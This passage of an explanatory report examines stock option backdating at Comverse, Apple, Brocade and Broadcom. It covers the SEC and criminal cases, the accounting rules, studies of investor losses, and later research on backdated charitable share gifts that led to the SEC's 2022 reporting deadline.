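The largest gain came from a grant to 1,633 employees dated October 18, 1999, when Comverse's shares closed at $93, their lowest price of the quarter. According to the SEC, Sorin did not send out the consent forms until November 23, when the shares closed at $127.06. Each option was by then in the money by

$127.06 − $93 = $34.06,

and the whole grant of 3,834,333 options by about $130.6 million. Alexander's 315,000 options accounted for $10.7 million of that. Under APB 25, Comverse should have recorded the discount as an expense, spread over the years before employees could use all their options. It recorded nothing. The false date also let employees use their options more than a month early, because the waiting period ran from it.

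The SEC identified seven company-wide grants between 1991 and 2001 and alleged that Comverse backdated all of them. The last column of the table shows the number of options multiplied by the rise in the share price.

| Official date | Exercise price | Approval, according to the SEC | Share price then | Options | Total discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 15, 1996 | $23.75 | about September 10, 1996 | $36.50 | 459,027 | $5.9 million |
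| May 28, 1997 | $44.25 | June 16, 1997 or later | $45.75 | 711,000 | $1.1 million |
| January 27, 1998 | $31.25 | February 19, 1998 or later | $45.31 | 3,109,473 | $43.7 million |
| October 9, 1998 | $30.00 | October 15, 1998 or later | $36.50 | 744,000 | $4.8 million |
| October 18, 1999 | $93.00 | November 23, 1999 or later | $127.06 | 3,834,333 | $130.6 million |
| November 30, 2000 | $85.00 | March 2, 2001 or later | $76.06 | 8,769,360 | none |
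| October 22, 2001 | $16.05 | December 18, 2001 | $20.77 | 9,446,407 | $44.6 million |

Alexander and Kreinberg allegedly chose the date of the November 2000 grant around December 13, when the shares closed at $112.12, and the company told at least some employees about their options. Sorin did not send the committee the approval forms until March, after the price had fallen below $85. An honestly dated March grant would have been better for the employees because its exercise price would have been lower. The company seems by then to have treated the committee's approval as a formality that could wait.

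Comverse also made at least 19 smaller grants, often to recruit someone or to keep an unhappy employee. On May 9, 2001, Kreinberg e-mailed Sorin and the assistant that one of these grants should be dated April 9, at $52.97 a share. The forms went out on May 10, when the shares closed at $74.

In another case, the company chose a grant date to fit a price that Alexander had already promised. In August 2000 he promised a recruit 40,000 options at $76.125, a price at which the shares had never closed. Kreinberg asked the assistant for the latest date that would fit, and the company settled on August 11, when the shares had closed at $76.0625. The recruit did not start work until September, so the official grant date fell before he was an employee, which the option plans did not allow.

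The SEC found no evidence that the committee ever approved one small grant, dated February 2, 1998. Managers also changed recipients and amounts after the committee had signed, without asking it to approve the changes.

### Invented employees and a changed date

The SEC alleged that in 1999 Alexander wanted a reserve of options that he could hand out without asking the committee. The assistant opened a database account called "I.M. Fantom", later renamed "Fargo". The assistant then added at least 35 invented employees to the list for the October 1999 grant, each with the assistant's home address and about 5,000 options. After the committee signed, the assistant moved those options into the account. In 2001, the assistant did the same with at least 25 new names and 10,000 options each.

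The method in between, for the November 2000 grant, was cruder. Kreinberg allegedly had the assistant delete the account's line from the committee's printout but leave its roughly 250,000 options in the total. Anyone who added up the lines would have found the discrepancy, but the list had more than 3,500 recipients. He also had the page on the account removed from a printout for the auditors, Deloitte & Touche.

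Alexander gave about 175,000 of these options to real people. One executive in Israel received about 89,000 that were already at least $4 million in the money, and quickly cashed them in.

Alexander and Kreinberg closed the account on April 29, 2002, when they expected Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In March 2006, after a newspaper reporter's call alarmed the company, Kreinberg allegedly logged in with the assistant's password and changed the closing date to June 20, 2002. Comverse had canceled millions of other options in June 2002, so the account's closing would have been harder to notice.

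Kreinberg then put the original date back, but realized that the database would show that someone had opened the account in March 2006. According to the FBI agent's statement, he called himself an "idiot" and asked the assistant to make a small change to every account so that they would all show the same access date. The access record alone would not have identified him, because he had used someone else's password.

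### What the Comverse executives admitted

Alexander first told a company lawyer that he had noticed a dip in the share price and decided on the grants that same day. According to the FBI agent's statement, all three had admitted backdating to company lawyers before the end of March. Officials expected them to challenge the use of those statements in court.

Sorin pleaded guilty in November 2006, admitting that he had conspired with Alexander to backdate options and falsify financial statements, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Former Comverse Counsel Settles on Backdating Charges*. He settled the SEC's civil case the following January. Kreinberg had pleaded guilty in October and settled with the SEC the same month. He agreed to be barred from serving as an officer or director and to pay nearly $2.4 million in past gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Jacob ("Kobi") Alexander, David Kreinberg,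 and William F. Sorin* (2006).

Alexander had moved to Namibia shortly before the charges and fought extradition for a decade. His 2010 settlement with the SEC barred him for life from running a public company (Board Agenda, *Backdating is back in SEC settlement*, 2010). He returned to New York in August 2016 and pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Jacob “Kobi” Alexander Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud*, 2016). Prosecutors called his return an extradition, while Globes' *Kobi Alexander released from prison* described it as voluntary.

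In February 2017 a judge sentenced Alexander to 30 months in prison, the longest term in any backdating case. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Jacob “Kobi” Alexander Sentenced To 30 Months In Prison For Securities Fraud*, he paid $60 million in forfeiture and civil settlements. One of his two co-defendants had received a year in prison and the other time served, according to the Press Herald. Prosecutors also said that Alexander had offered to bribe a witness to lie to investigators, but he was convicted only of securities fraud. His criminal case covered 1998 to 2006, so the account of earlier grants, such as the one dated July 1996, rests mainly on the SEC's allegations.

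### Apple's grant of January 2001

The SEC's 2007 *Complaint* charged Nancy Heinen, Apple's general counsel, who also prepared and certified the board's minutes, and Fred Anderson, its chief financial officer. The case concerned two grants. The first gave 4.8 million options to six senior executives, including one million to Anderson and 400,000 to Heinen.

Apple's board had been considering this grant since late 2000. The SEC alleged that on January 30, 2001, Heinen e-mailed the chief executive, Steve Jobs, a list of that month's closing prices and suggested dating the grant January 10, at $16.563. The price had been lower on January 2, at $14.875, but a grant on that date would have come just before Apple announced new products at the Macworld trade show. It might have looked spring-loaded, meaning improperly timed to precede good news.

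Over the next two days, Heinen consulted Anderson, and Jobs agreed to use the price from January 17, which was $16.81. She had a lawyer on her staff draft a written consent with that effective date and sent it to the directors with a memo dated February 1. By February 7 she had their signatures. The shares closed that day at $20.75, so the options were in the money by

4.8 million × ($20.75 − $16.81) = $18.9 million,

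which Apple did not record as an expense. Unlike the Comverse committee, Apple's directors had a cover memo with a later date than the form, so the discrepancy was in front of them when they signed.

### Minutes for a meeting on October 19

The second grant, of 7.5 million options, went to Jobs himself. Apple's board did approve it on August 29, 2001, at that day's closing price of $17.83. But Jobs was unhappy with the vesting schedule, which set when he could use the options, and negotiations lasted until December. By then Apple had missed a deadline for reporting the August grant to the SEC and had closed its fiscal year without its auditor, KPMG, knowing of the grant.

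On December 17, the SEC alleged, Heinen sent the chair of the compensation committee three months of closing prices and suggested picking a day on which the committee had held a telephone call. He and Jobs settled the terms the next day, when the shares closed at $21.01. The day after that, he e-mailed the full board that the grant date would be October 19. The price on that date was $18.30, which left out an expense of

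7.5 million × ($21.01 − $18.30) = $20.3 million.

The committee had spoken on October 19, but the paperwork required a decision by the board. According to the SEC, Heinen had her staff write minutes in January 2002 for a "Special Meeting" of the board on October 19, at which all the directors except Jobs supposedly approved the grant. She signed the minutes and a certificate vouching for them. She also put the company's seal on the certificate and stated that she had signed and sealed it on November 2, 2001, about two months before it was made.

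The board's approved minutes of its August meeting recorded the grant to Jobs, so they conflicted with the invented minutes. The SEC alleged that Heinen had the passage about the grant removed from the official copy and a similar one removed from the minutes of an October committee meeting. KPMG received only the altered versions and the invented minutes.

Because of the two grants together, Apple overstated its operating income for fiscal 2002 by 71 percent and its net income by 16 percent.

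### Settlements and Apple's own findings

Anderson and Heinen both settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Anderson agreed to pay about $3.5 million when the SEC brought the case. The SEC said he should have noticed what Heinen was doing and corrected the accounts, but did not accuse him of planning the backdating (SEC, 2007). Heinen settled in August 2008 for $2.2 million, a five-year bar from serving as an officer or director, and a three-year suspension from practicing as a lawyer before the SEC (SEC, 2008). Most of her payment was the discount on the 400,000 options she had received and cashed in.

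The SEC brought no action against Apple itself, partly because the company had been unusually cooperative. Apple reported the problem promptly, commissioned an independent investigation, shared the results and introduced new controls.

That investigation covered more than 650,000 e-mails and documents. Apple (2006) announced in October that grants on 15 dates appeared to be dated earlier than their approval. Apple said Jobs had known "in a few instances" that someone had picked favorable dates, but had not benefited and had not understood the accounting. By the end of December the count had risen to 6,428 grants on 42 dates, and Apple now said in its annual report that Jobs "was aware or recommended the selection of some favorable grant dates" (quoted in *Jobs Helped Pick 'Favorable' Dates For Option Grants*, Wingfield, Stecklow and Forelle, 2006). Apple acknowledged that the October 19 board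 meeting had not taken place, but found no evidence that any current manager had known the record was false. Apple (2006) also said that its board had "complete confidence" in Jobs.

Yermack, whose early study helped start the research on grant dates, told the reporters that Apple had "pretty much admitted" that Jobs was directly involved in a fraud. Whether Jobs gained from the October 19 date is less clear. He never exercised the options, and in 2003 he gave them up, together with an older grant, for five million restricted shares worth about $75 million. An analyst estimated that the false date had added about $2 million to the value of the surrendered options. Apple would not say how it chose five million shares, so outsiders could not tell whether the $2 million had affected the number.

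Anderson's lawyer disputed the finding about the accounting. According to Fortune's *SEC sees Apple backdating as one woman fraud spree* (2007), he said that Anderson had explained the accounting consequences to Jobs in January 2001. He also said that Jobs had assured Anderson that the board had already approved the grant. The lawyer was defending his client and Apple's directors their chief executive, so neither was impartial. The government never charged Jobs, according to the ABA Journal.

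### The records that gave the dates away

Comverse's scheme depended on undated signatures, and on three executives and an assistant preparing nearly everything that the committee and the auditors saw. But the messages about the forms were dated. A director cannot sign a form before receiving it, so the earliest possible date of approval is the day Sorin sent it out. The assistant's later messages and database entries help to fix the latest possible date. For the grant dated April 9, 2001, the forms went out on May 10, and on May 21 the assistant told a colleague that the committee had approved it. The committee must have signed between those two days, at least a month after the official date.

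At Apple, the deception depended on the auditors reading only the official minutes, which Heinen controlled. She did not control every copy, since the directors had received a draft of the August minutes and approved them in November with the grant to Jobs still included. The SEC did not explain how it established that the October 19 minutes were written in January 2002. But the committee chair's e-mail of December 19 is hard to reconcile with those minutes, because it told the directors the grant's terms and date, which they would already have known if they had approved it at a meeting in October.

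Comverse's share prices had made it look suspicious before anyone opened its files. Apple's share prices would have been weaker evidence, because Heinen advised against using the lowest price in January and, for Jobs's grant, suggested a day on which the committee had held a call. Her e-mails with the lists of closing prices were much better evidence that someone had chosen the dates afterwards.

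## Brocade and Broadcom: two prosecutions and their outcomes

No jury heard the Comverse or Apple cases, but federal prosecutors tried executives of two California technology companies: Brocade Communications Systems, which made switches for data networks, and Broadcom, which designed communications chips. The main dispute in both cases was what the defendants had known and intended. Prosecutors eventually won the Brocade case and lost the Broadcom case.

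### A committee of one at Brocade

Brocade went public in May 1999 and hired more than 1,150 people between October 1999 and October 2002, using options to attract the ones it most wanted. Company rules let its chief executive, Gregory Reyes, approve grants to employees below officer rank by himself, as "a sort of one-person committee", according to the federal appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Reyes* (9th Cir. 2011). A committee of outside directors had to approve grants to officers.

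Reyes was the only member of his committee at Brocade and had no reason to hold meetings, but the company recorded his decisions in minutes. The SEC alleged that he and others invented the meetings. No other member could contradict the date, whereas at Comverse two committee members could tell the FBI what they had thought they were signing.

The SEC gave the most detail in its complaint against Michael Byrd, who was Brocade's chief financial officer until 2001 and then its president. According to the SEC, Byrd tried to recruit Richard Geruson as head of marketing in the autumn of 2001. Geruson turned the job down in November and accepted a different one on January 23, 2002. About two weeks later, Reyes signed minutes of an October 30, 2001 meeting. The minutes listed Geruson as hired that day, before he had turned down the marketing job, and gave him options at $24.20.

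On February 1, 2002, Reyes interviewed a candidate for sales director and asked colleagues to give the man the option price from the company's first quarter, which had ended six days earlier. The shares were trading at about $37 on the day of the interview. Reyes later signed minutes that dated both the grant and the hiring November 28, 2001, when the shares had closed at $28.82.

Some of the false hiring dates came from a part-time program. In October 1999, accounting rule makers were working on the definition of an employee. Companies had to record options granted to anyone else as an expense. Byrd suggested putting recruits on the payroll early and paying them "for four hours a week until they start." He called this a "silly solution". The SEC alleged that Brocade then gave recruits part-time start dates on which they had not worked. One vice president's offer letter was dated June 12,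 2000, although a recruiting manager was still asking for permission to make the offer on June 23. Between those dates the share price rose by about $22, which made his 125,000 options worth an extra $2.7 million.

When the SEC and prosecutors announced the first charges, Linda Thomsen, the SEC's head of enforcement, showed reporters a chart of Brocade's share price in fiscal 2002 and pointed out that every option grant on it fell at a monthly or quarterly low (*Remarks at Press Conference on Actions Against Brocade Communications Systems, Inc*).

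Estimates of the effect on Brocade's accounts vary widely. In January 2005 the company cut its reported income for 1999 to 2001 by $304 million and raised its 2002 income by $60 million (SEC, 2006). At Reyes's second trial, prosecutors presented evidence that Brocade had overstated its net income by almost $1 billion between 2000 and 2004. Part of the gap may come from the accounting method. If a company treats an option's price as still open to change, it has to adjust the expense as the share price moves, so the same grants can produce very different totals. Brocade paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the charges (SEC, *Brocade to Pay $7 Million Penalty to Settle Charges*, 2007).

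### The trials of Reyes and Jensen

In the summer of 2006, prosecutors charged Reyes and Stephanie Jensen, Brocade's head of human resources, in the first backdating cases to reach a jury. The court tried them separately because Reyes had declared that he would testify in Jensen's favor at a separate trial, but he never did.

Reyes's defense was that he had signed the grants without meaning to deceive anyone, and that the finance department knew about the dates and was responsible for the accounts. In his closing argument, the prosecutor told the jury that finance employees "don't have any idea" that backdating was going on. In August 2007 the jury convicted Reyes on all ten counts, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court orders new trial in Brocade case* (2009). Judge Charles Breyer sentenced him to 21 months in prison and a $15 million fine.

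Finance executives had told the FBI that they knew about the backdating. According to their statements, the controller had complained about fraudulent practices and eventually resigned. In *United States v. Reyes* (2009), the Ninth Circuit found that the prosecutor had told the jury the finance department did not know, a claim he knew to be false or had strong reason to doubt, and it ordered a new trial. The judges thought the case against Reyes was relatively strong, but the jury had deliberated for seven days and the false statement concerned the central point of his defense. The finance department's knowledge would not have made the accounts correct, but it made it easier to believe that Reyes had left the accounting to the experts.

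At the retrial in early 2010, Reyes admitted backdating but denied knowing about the misreported expense or being responsible for it. His admission contradicted his first lawyer's press releases, which had said that "Mr. Reyes did not backdate options." A lawyer who had investigated Brocade for the company testified that Reyes had also denied backdating to him. A human resources employee testified that he had been instructed not to discuss backdating by e-mail, to avoid an "audit trail".

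Prosecutors also tried to show a motive. Reyes had received 11 million backdated options with a potential gain of about $130 million, though he had exercised only 40,000 of them, for a profit of about $2 million. The judge did not let jurors hear that he had made $500 million selling Brocade shares, because they might have convicted him for being rich. The jury acquitted Reyes of conspiracy and convicted him on every other count. He received 18 months in prison and another $15 million fine, and the appeals court upheld the result in October 2011.

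Another jury had convicted Jensen of falsifying records and of conspiracy, and Judge Breyer sentenced her to four months in prison. The appeals court upheld her conviction but ordered a new sentence because Breyer had punished her partly for Reyes's false declaration, which her lawyer had obtained and presented.

### What a false date did not prove

The judge told Reyes's second jury that backdating was not in itself illegal. Prosecutors had to connect the false date to false accounts, and then to the defendant's state of mind.

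Jensen wanted the jury to convict her only if she knew she was breaking the law. The appeals court held that it was enough that she knew the records were false, knew that falsifying them was wrong, and had not acted "through ignorance, mistake, or accident." Under this standard, confusion about the accounting rules would be a defense, but ignorance of the securities laws would not excuse someone who knowingly wrote a false date. The evidence against Jensen included her instructions to employees not to discuss options by phone or e-mail.

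*Intent to defraud.* To convict Reyes of fraud, the jury had to find that he meant to deceive, which required more than knowledge. The false date was some evidence of this intent. As Judge Breyer wrote in a ruling quoted in Fortune's *Brocade judge denies Reyes new trial in blunt terms* (2007), a company "can give away options without backdating them", so the chief purpose of backdating was to avoid the expense. This is close to Parloff's argument that an honest company gains nothing from a false date. But it explains only why a company would backdate. An individual executive might have followed an existing practice, so prosecutors needed evidence about what he understood.

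A false statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. Reyes argued that an option expense uses no cash, so leaving it out should not affect what investors would pay for the shares. The appeals judges called this a "highly theoretical and distorted reading" of the standard. Two Brocade investors had testified that they cared about accurate earnings and sold shares after the company announced its restatement. The judges also said that a restatement does not by itself prove that the original error was material, though a jury may consider it.

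### Broadcom's $2.22 billion

In January 2007 Broadcom restated its accounts for 1998 to 2005 and added $2.22 billion in pay expense, more than forty times the amount at Affiliated Computer Services. Broadcom's co-founders, Henry Nicholas and Henry Samueli, made up the committee that approved options for ordinary employees.

The SEC alleged in its complaint against Nancy Tullos, who ran human resources at Broadcom, that for most or all of as many as 88 grants, nobody had met or decided anything on the official date. The chief financial officer, William Ruehle, allegedly looked at the closing prices for several past Fridays, when the committee supposedly met, and picked the lowest. Grants to senior officers needed approval from two outside directors. One of them died in July 2001 and Broadcom left the seat empty, but in January 2002 Tullos confirmed to colleagues that the committee had approved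 a grant dated December 24.

The largest dispute with the auditors concerned a company-wide grant dated May 26, 2000, at $118.38, the lowest price in more than a year. Managers did not finish dividing the options among employees until September. When the auditors asked in late July about the delay, the shares were trading well above $200, and executives feared a $700 million charge. The auditors let the grant stand. Broadcom's director of financial reporting then warned Tullos and others to have "all the names and numbers ready before we select a price date" the next year.

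This episode supports both sides. An executive whose auditors had accepted a late allocation could reasonably think the practice was allowed. But after the warning, according to the SEC, the company kept choosing past dates. In January 2002 Tullos wrote that the chief executive "would like to find another opportunistic date" and listed two from the previous October with their prices. That July she complained that Ruehle would not let her put anything in writing because it would leave "an email trail of unfavorable dates."

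### Why the Broadcom case collapsed

Prosecutors charged Ruehle and Nicholas in 2008. That June, Samueli pleaded guilty to one count of lying to SEC investigators and agreed to pay $12 million. Judge Cormac Carney later rejected the deal because it might look as if a rich man were buying his way out of jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses charge against Broadcom co-founder*.

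Ruehle's trial lasted eight weeks, according to Skadden's *Charges Against William Ruehle Dismissed in Backdating Case* (2009), an account by the firm that defended him. Before the jury could decide, Carney ended the case. He gave his reasons in court on December 15, 2009, and they appear in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2009). He found that the government had intimidated and improperly influenced the three witnesses whom Ruehle needed to prove his innocence:

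- *Tullos* lost her new job after the lead prosecutor called her employer. Prosecutors then met her 26 times, and at least once told her that she would get no credit for cooperating unless she changed her account.
- *David Dull*, the general counsel, received immunity from the judge so that he could testify for the defense. The lead prosecutor then threatened to prosecute him if he repeated his earlier testimony to the SEC, and offered him gentle questioning if he spoke against Ruehle.
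- *Samueli* had, in the judge's view, pleaded guilty to a crime he had not committed. Carney had already thrown out the plea. He said that prosecutors had also leaked a false claim to the press and pressed Broadcom to remove Samueli from his job.

Carney struck Tullos's testimony, found too little other evidence that Ruehle had meant to break the law, and acquitted him, which barred prosecutors from trying him again. Carney also dismissed the backdating charges against Nicholas for good, because Nicholas needed the same three witnesses. The government's lawyers told Carney they disagreed.

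Prosecutors had committed misconduct in the Reyes case too, but the appeals court thought a new trial would remedy it. In the Broadcom case, prosecutors' misconduct had damaged the testimony, and a second jury would have heard from the same witnesses.

Carney also dismissed the SEC's civil case against Nicholas, Samueli, Ruehle and Dull. The agency could refile within 30 days, but he discouraged it. He said that the accounting standards had been unclear and that Apple and Microsoft had followed "the exact same practices". The comparison with Apple is weak evidence of innocence, because Apple had already admitted that one of its recorded board meetings never took place. The point about unclear standards is stronger, because Broadcom's own auditors had accepted the May 2000 grant. In January 2010 Carney told the SEC that it would not have enough evidence to get to trial without Tullos, and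 the agency dropped the case, according to the SEC's *Henry T. Nicholas III, Henry Samueli, William J. Ruehle, and David Dull* (2010).

Broadcom's option dates were still false after the acquittal, and the company's restatement stood. That same month, another judge approved a $118 million partial settlement of a lawsuit that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf, with Ruehle, Nicholas and Samueli still defendants (Associated Press, 2009). *Broadcom*, a legal newspaper's report, counts the case as the third failed prosecution for backdating (Friedman, 2009).

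### Slow paperwork or a chosen date

The SEC's accounting staff had tried to clarify the rules in their September 2006 letter, after nearly all the disputed grants. They presumed that a grant's terms stayed open until the company completed every step its own rules required, unless its conduct made clear that it had treated the terms as fixed earlier.

The table applies the letter to the example from the start of this report, in which the share price was $20 on March 15 and $30 on April 15. In every row, the papers are dated March 15 and the exercise price is $20.

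| What happened | Measurement date |
|---|---|
| The committee settled every award on March 15 and signed the papers on April 15 | March 15, if nothing was still open to change |
| The committee approved a fixed number of options for each job grade on March 15, and managers drew up the list later | March 15 |
| The committee approved a total on March 15, and managers decided who got what by April 15 | April 15 |
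| The recipient accepted the job on March 15 and began work on April 15 | generally April 15 |
| The committee decided on April 15 and chose March 15 for its price | April 15 |

The last three rows all show an expense of $10 an option, but only the last involves hindsight. Broadcom's May 2000 grant would have needed a later measurement date even if the committee had met on May 26, because managers were still dividing up the options in September. The $2.22 billion is therefore the expense Broadcom left out, and some of it may have come from late allocations, with no deliberate choice of date.

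The SEC staff's letter also offers ways to tell late paperwork from deliberate backdating. A company could not claim the earlier date if anyone had prepared documents to disguise what had happened, which would rule out slow paperwork as an excuse for Brocade's false offer letters. The staff's warning about withdrawn awards applies to Broadcom. In May 2002, according to the SEC, Tullos announced a grant dated May 10 at $24.54. The company abandoned it when the shares kept falling and later settled on July 3, at $15.74. A committee whose only problem was late signatures would have kept the first date. The staff added that a small error could be material if it was intentional, so intent mattered to the accounts as well as in court.

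### How much shareholders lost

Some prominent commentators thought the whole affair was silly, according to *Backdate Update*, an article by the NCEO, which promotes employee ownership. *The impact of the options backdating scandal on shareholders* (Bernile and Jarrell, 2009) sets out the serious version of their argument in order to test it. The argument is that an option expense takes no cash out of the company, and that investors who knew the number of options and the exercise price could work out what the options were worth, whatever date the papers carried. Correcting the accounts changed past earnings, but tax corrections had more often brought companies money than cost them any. The lawyers and accountants typically cost several million dollars, which is very little for companies with a median market value of $1.74 billion.

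Officials called it fraud. Thomsen said that falsifying pay expense was "no less fraudulent than falsifying revenue."

Narayanan and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 7 percent on average, or about $400 million per company, when companies' backdating came to light. If the commentators were right, prices should hardly have moved. An earlier version of the study covered 45 companies over the 21 days around the news and put the loss at 8 percent, or $510 million. The law professor Sjostrom (2006) wrote in *Backdating did harm investors* that this made it untenable to argue that investors had suffered little or no harm.

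Finance professors Gennaro Bernile and Gregg Jarrell examined 764 news reports about 129 companies that The Wall Street Journal had linked to the scandal. According to the NCEO, they also found that share prices fell about 7 percent relative to the market. If investors were worried only about legal bills, companies with more backdating to clean up should have lost more, but the number and value of past grants did not predict larger losses. Losses were greater where the company looked more likely to be guilty and where the restatement was bigger. At companies that had performed poorly in the previous year, shareholders did better when senior managers tainted by the scandal left. Bernile and Jarrell concluded that investors had mainly lost confidence in the managers.

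This fits the evidence better than the argument that backdating was a technicality. It also supports the appeals court's rejection of Reyes's theory that investors ignore non-cash expenses, although an average over 129 companies cannot prove that the error was material at any particular one.

The size of the loss is less certain. *The effect of the options backdating scandal on the stock-price performance*, an earlier working paper by Bernile, Jarrell and Mulcahey, estimated losses of 20 to 50 percent at 110 companies, or well over $100 billion in total. It tracked the shares for nearly two years, long enough for many other things to affect prices, so the estimates near 7 percent are more believable.

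Narayanan and his co-authors weighed the $400 million loss against the executives' gain, which they put at about $500,000 per company a year. The ratio is 800 to 1, but it compares a one-time loss with a single year's gain. Over ten years of backdating, it would be 80 to 1. The comparison also leaves out the gains of ordinary employees, who often received most of the options. Alexander, for example, received about 8 percent of the discount on Comverse's October 1999 grant.

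A fall in the share price on bad news also doesn't measure money taken from the company, because part of the fall may correct a price that false earnings had kept too high. In that case, investors who bought during the false years and still held the shares when the news broke lost money, while those who sold earlier gained. The few class actions that had settled when Bernile and Jarrell wrote returned little of the loss, with a median award below 1.5 percent of the company's market value before the scandal.

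## Share gifts and spring-loaded grants: timing practices after 2002

The two-day reporting deadline of 2002 covered option grants and share sales but not gifts. An executive who gave shares to a charity could still report the gift on the yearly Form 5, up to 410 days later, as Avci, Schipani and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Insider Giving*.

An American who gives shares to charity can deduct their market value on the date of the gift from taxable income and avoid capital gains tax on their earlier rise in price. The donor therefore wants a date when the price was high, the opposite of what an option recipient wants.

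Suppose an executive decides on April 15 to give 100,000 shares to a charity. The shares trade at $20, down from $30 on March 15. The deduction is $2 million, which saves $667,000 at a combined tax rate of one-third. If the executive backdates the gift to March 15, the deduction rises to $3 million and saves $1 million. The charity receives the same shares either way, and other taxpayers bear the extra $333,000.

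### Gifts to executives' own foundations

Yermack, whose 1990s study had shown how well chief executives' option grants were timed, later examined their gifts. In *Deductio ad absurdum*, Yermack (2008) recalls an earlier backdated gift, Richard Nixon's donation of his vice-presidential papers to the National Archives. Nixon claimed a $576,000 deduction for a gift in early 1969, but a federal archivist told Congress that the true date was about a year later, after a change in the law had made the deduction worthless. Nixon denied knowing about the backdating but had to repay the Treasury, and his tax adviser was sentenced to four months in jail. The papers had no share price, so a statistical test could not have exposed the false date.

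Yermack studied gifts worth at least $1 million that chairmen and chief executives made to their own family foundations between mid-2003 and the end of 2005. A family foundation is a charity that the donor usually runs with relatives. The donor takes the whole deduction at once, while the foundation has to give away only about 5 percent of its assets a year. Because the donor controls both sides of the transfer, no independent recipient can dispute the date.

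Yermack matched the executives' SEC forms with the foundations' tax returns and found 150 such gifts from 89 executives, worth about $670 million. Relative to the market, the shares on average rose about 3 percent in the month before a gift, peaked exactly on the reported date, and fell about 3 percent in the month after. Executives' large gifts to other recipients also came near peaks, but the shares fell more slowly afterwards.

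In the weeks after the foundation gifts, the shares beat the market in about 40 percent of cases and trailed it in about 60 percent. Yermack inferred that executives had timed one gift in five, which matches the result of Heron and Lie's formula for options (1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20). With 150 gifts, the standard error is about 8 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 36 percent. The estimate is probably also a little high, because a few stocks with very large gains raise the market average, so slightly more than half of all shares trail it in an ordinary month.

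If the timed gifts account for all of the average fall in share price, the shares fell about 15 percent after each timed gift. By Yermack's estimate, the donor of a typical $3 million gift would then have saved an extra $150,000 in tax.

Executives could have achieved this by backdating or by giving shares when they knew bad news was coming. Yermack compared the gift dates with the companies' quarterly earnings announcements. Eighteen gifts came on the day of an announcement or in the next four trading days, and in 15 of those cases the announcement had raised the share price. Giving shares after good news is public takes no inside knowledge. Five gifts came in the week before an announcement, and the price then fell in four cases. This is more suspicious, but five gifts is a very small sample.

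To look for backdating, Yermack borrowed three tests from the option studies:

- *Reporting lag*: outside December, gifts to family foundations were better timed the longer the executive took to report them. Gifts to other recipients showed no such link.
- *Scheduled dates*: many taxpayers give in December, so gifts in that month resemble scheduled grants. Their timing had no significant link to the reporting lag.
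- *Market movements*: gifts showed no tendency to fall on days when the whole market was high.

The third test was the most persuasive for options, and Yermack accepted that the case for backdated gifts was less complete without it. But Lie needed thousands of grants to detect the market effect, so its absence here is only weak evidence against backdating. The published article, Yermack (2009), in *Deductio' ad absurdum*, is worded a little more strongly than the draft, and its abstract says that some chief executives "fraudulently" backdated gifts.

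For about 30 percent of the gifts, the date on the executive's SEC form differed from the date on the foundation's tax return, often by only a day or two. Yermack also found four large gifts in the tax returns that were missing from the database of insiders' filings, three of which came just before steep price falls. For an electronic transfer, the gift date under the tax rules is the day the company records it in its books. An executive who reported a false date would therefore need help from the company's staff, or the date would conflict with the company's records, which outsiders can't see.

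### Gifts by large shareholders

*Manipulative Games of Gifts by Corporate Executives*, by Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, reported a similar pattern in executives' gifts. Share prices rose about 6 percent more than the market in the year before the gift and fell about 5 percent in the year after. *Insider Giving*, which they wrote with the law professor Andrew Verstein, studied shareholders who owned more than 10 percent of a company but held no office in it.

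Avci and colleagues open with the case of George Karfunkel, a Kodak director. In July 2020, news of a possible government contract sent Kodak's shares from about $2 to $60, and within days they fell to $6. Before the fall, Karfunkel gave away 3 million shares with a nominal value of $112 million. Avci and colleagues estimate that the tax benefits were probably worth over $70 million, nearly four times what the shares would have sold for after the fall. He later canceled a third of the gift retroactively. Avci and colleagues raise the possibility of backdating but do not claim to know whether it happened. The law firm that investigated for Kodak had no access to the charity's records, and Karfunkel was the only one of the charity's officers and directors it could interview.

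One study examined 9,858 gifts of stock by large shareholders at 1,655 companies from 1986 to 2020. The shares beat the market by about 6 percent in the year before the gift and trailed it by about 4 percent in the year after. Ordinary skill is unlikely to explain this timing, because large shareholders' 417,309 purchases and sales over the same period showed little sign of inside knowledge.

| Time between gift and report | Abnormal return, year before the gift | Abnormal return, year after the gift |
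|---|---|---|
| Two days or less | +4.4% | +3.2% |
| 3 to 20 days | +5% | −5% |
| More than 20 days | +6.5% | −5.5% |

Avci and colleagues treat this as evidence of backdating, since only the slower reporters had time to pick a peak. But the table covers a year on each side of the gift, and a donor who reported within 20 days had at most 20 days of hindsight, which can't explain a fall that continued for months. The late filers may have included more people with something to hide. When they left out 2006 to 2015, when the option scandal might have made donors cautious, Avci and colleagues found that the 3-to-20-day group had the larger fall, 8.2 percent against 7.5 percent, although backdating should have produced the reverse.

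Avci and colleagues' test points mainly to inside information. Shares fell by about 4.8 percent after the gift was reported, when it was too late to change the date. In the option studies, Heron and Lie had found almost no movement after filing. Avci and colleagues conclude that executives leaked news to large shareholders and that backdating played a smaller part.

They also suggest that manipulated gifts by shareholders and executives together may have produced $10 billion in excess deductions a year. This looks like a slip, because their figure for all the gifts is a little over $300 billion, or roughly $9 billion a year over 35 years. $10 billion is closer to a plausible total for the whole period.

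Donors have the opposite incentive when they give shares to relatives, because a low price on the gift date can reduce gift and estate taxes. *The gift that keeps on giving* reports that chief executives' family gifts generally followed temporary price drops and preceded large rises, and that some appeared to be backdated. Yermack had found no link between family transfers and earnings announcements, and had assumed that the dates of these transfers didn't matter for tax. Donors seem to have sought high prices for charitable gifts and low ones for family gifts, which makes it harder to attribute the patterns to habit.

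### The 2022 deadline for gifts

In December 2022 the SEC extended the two-business-day reporting deadline to gifts. The final rule cites *Insider Giving* and adopts its proposal, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Schipani and Seyhun teach. The SEC was concerned in part that donors were backdating gifts to increase their tax benefits, the National Law Review reports. The amendments took effect on February 27, 2023, according to the SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures*, though the National Law Review says the gift deadline took effect on April 1. People who *receive* shares as gifts can still report them on Form 5.

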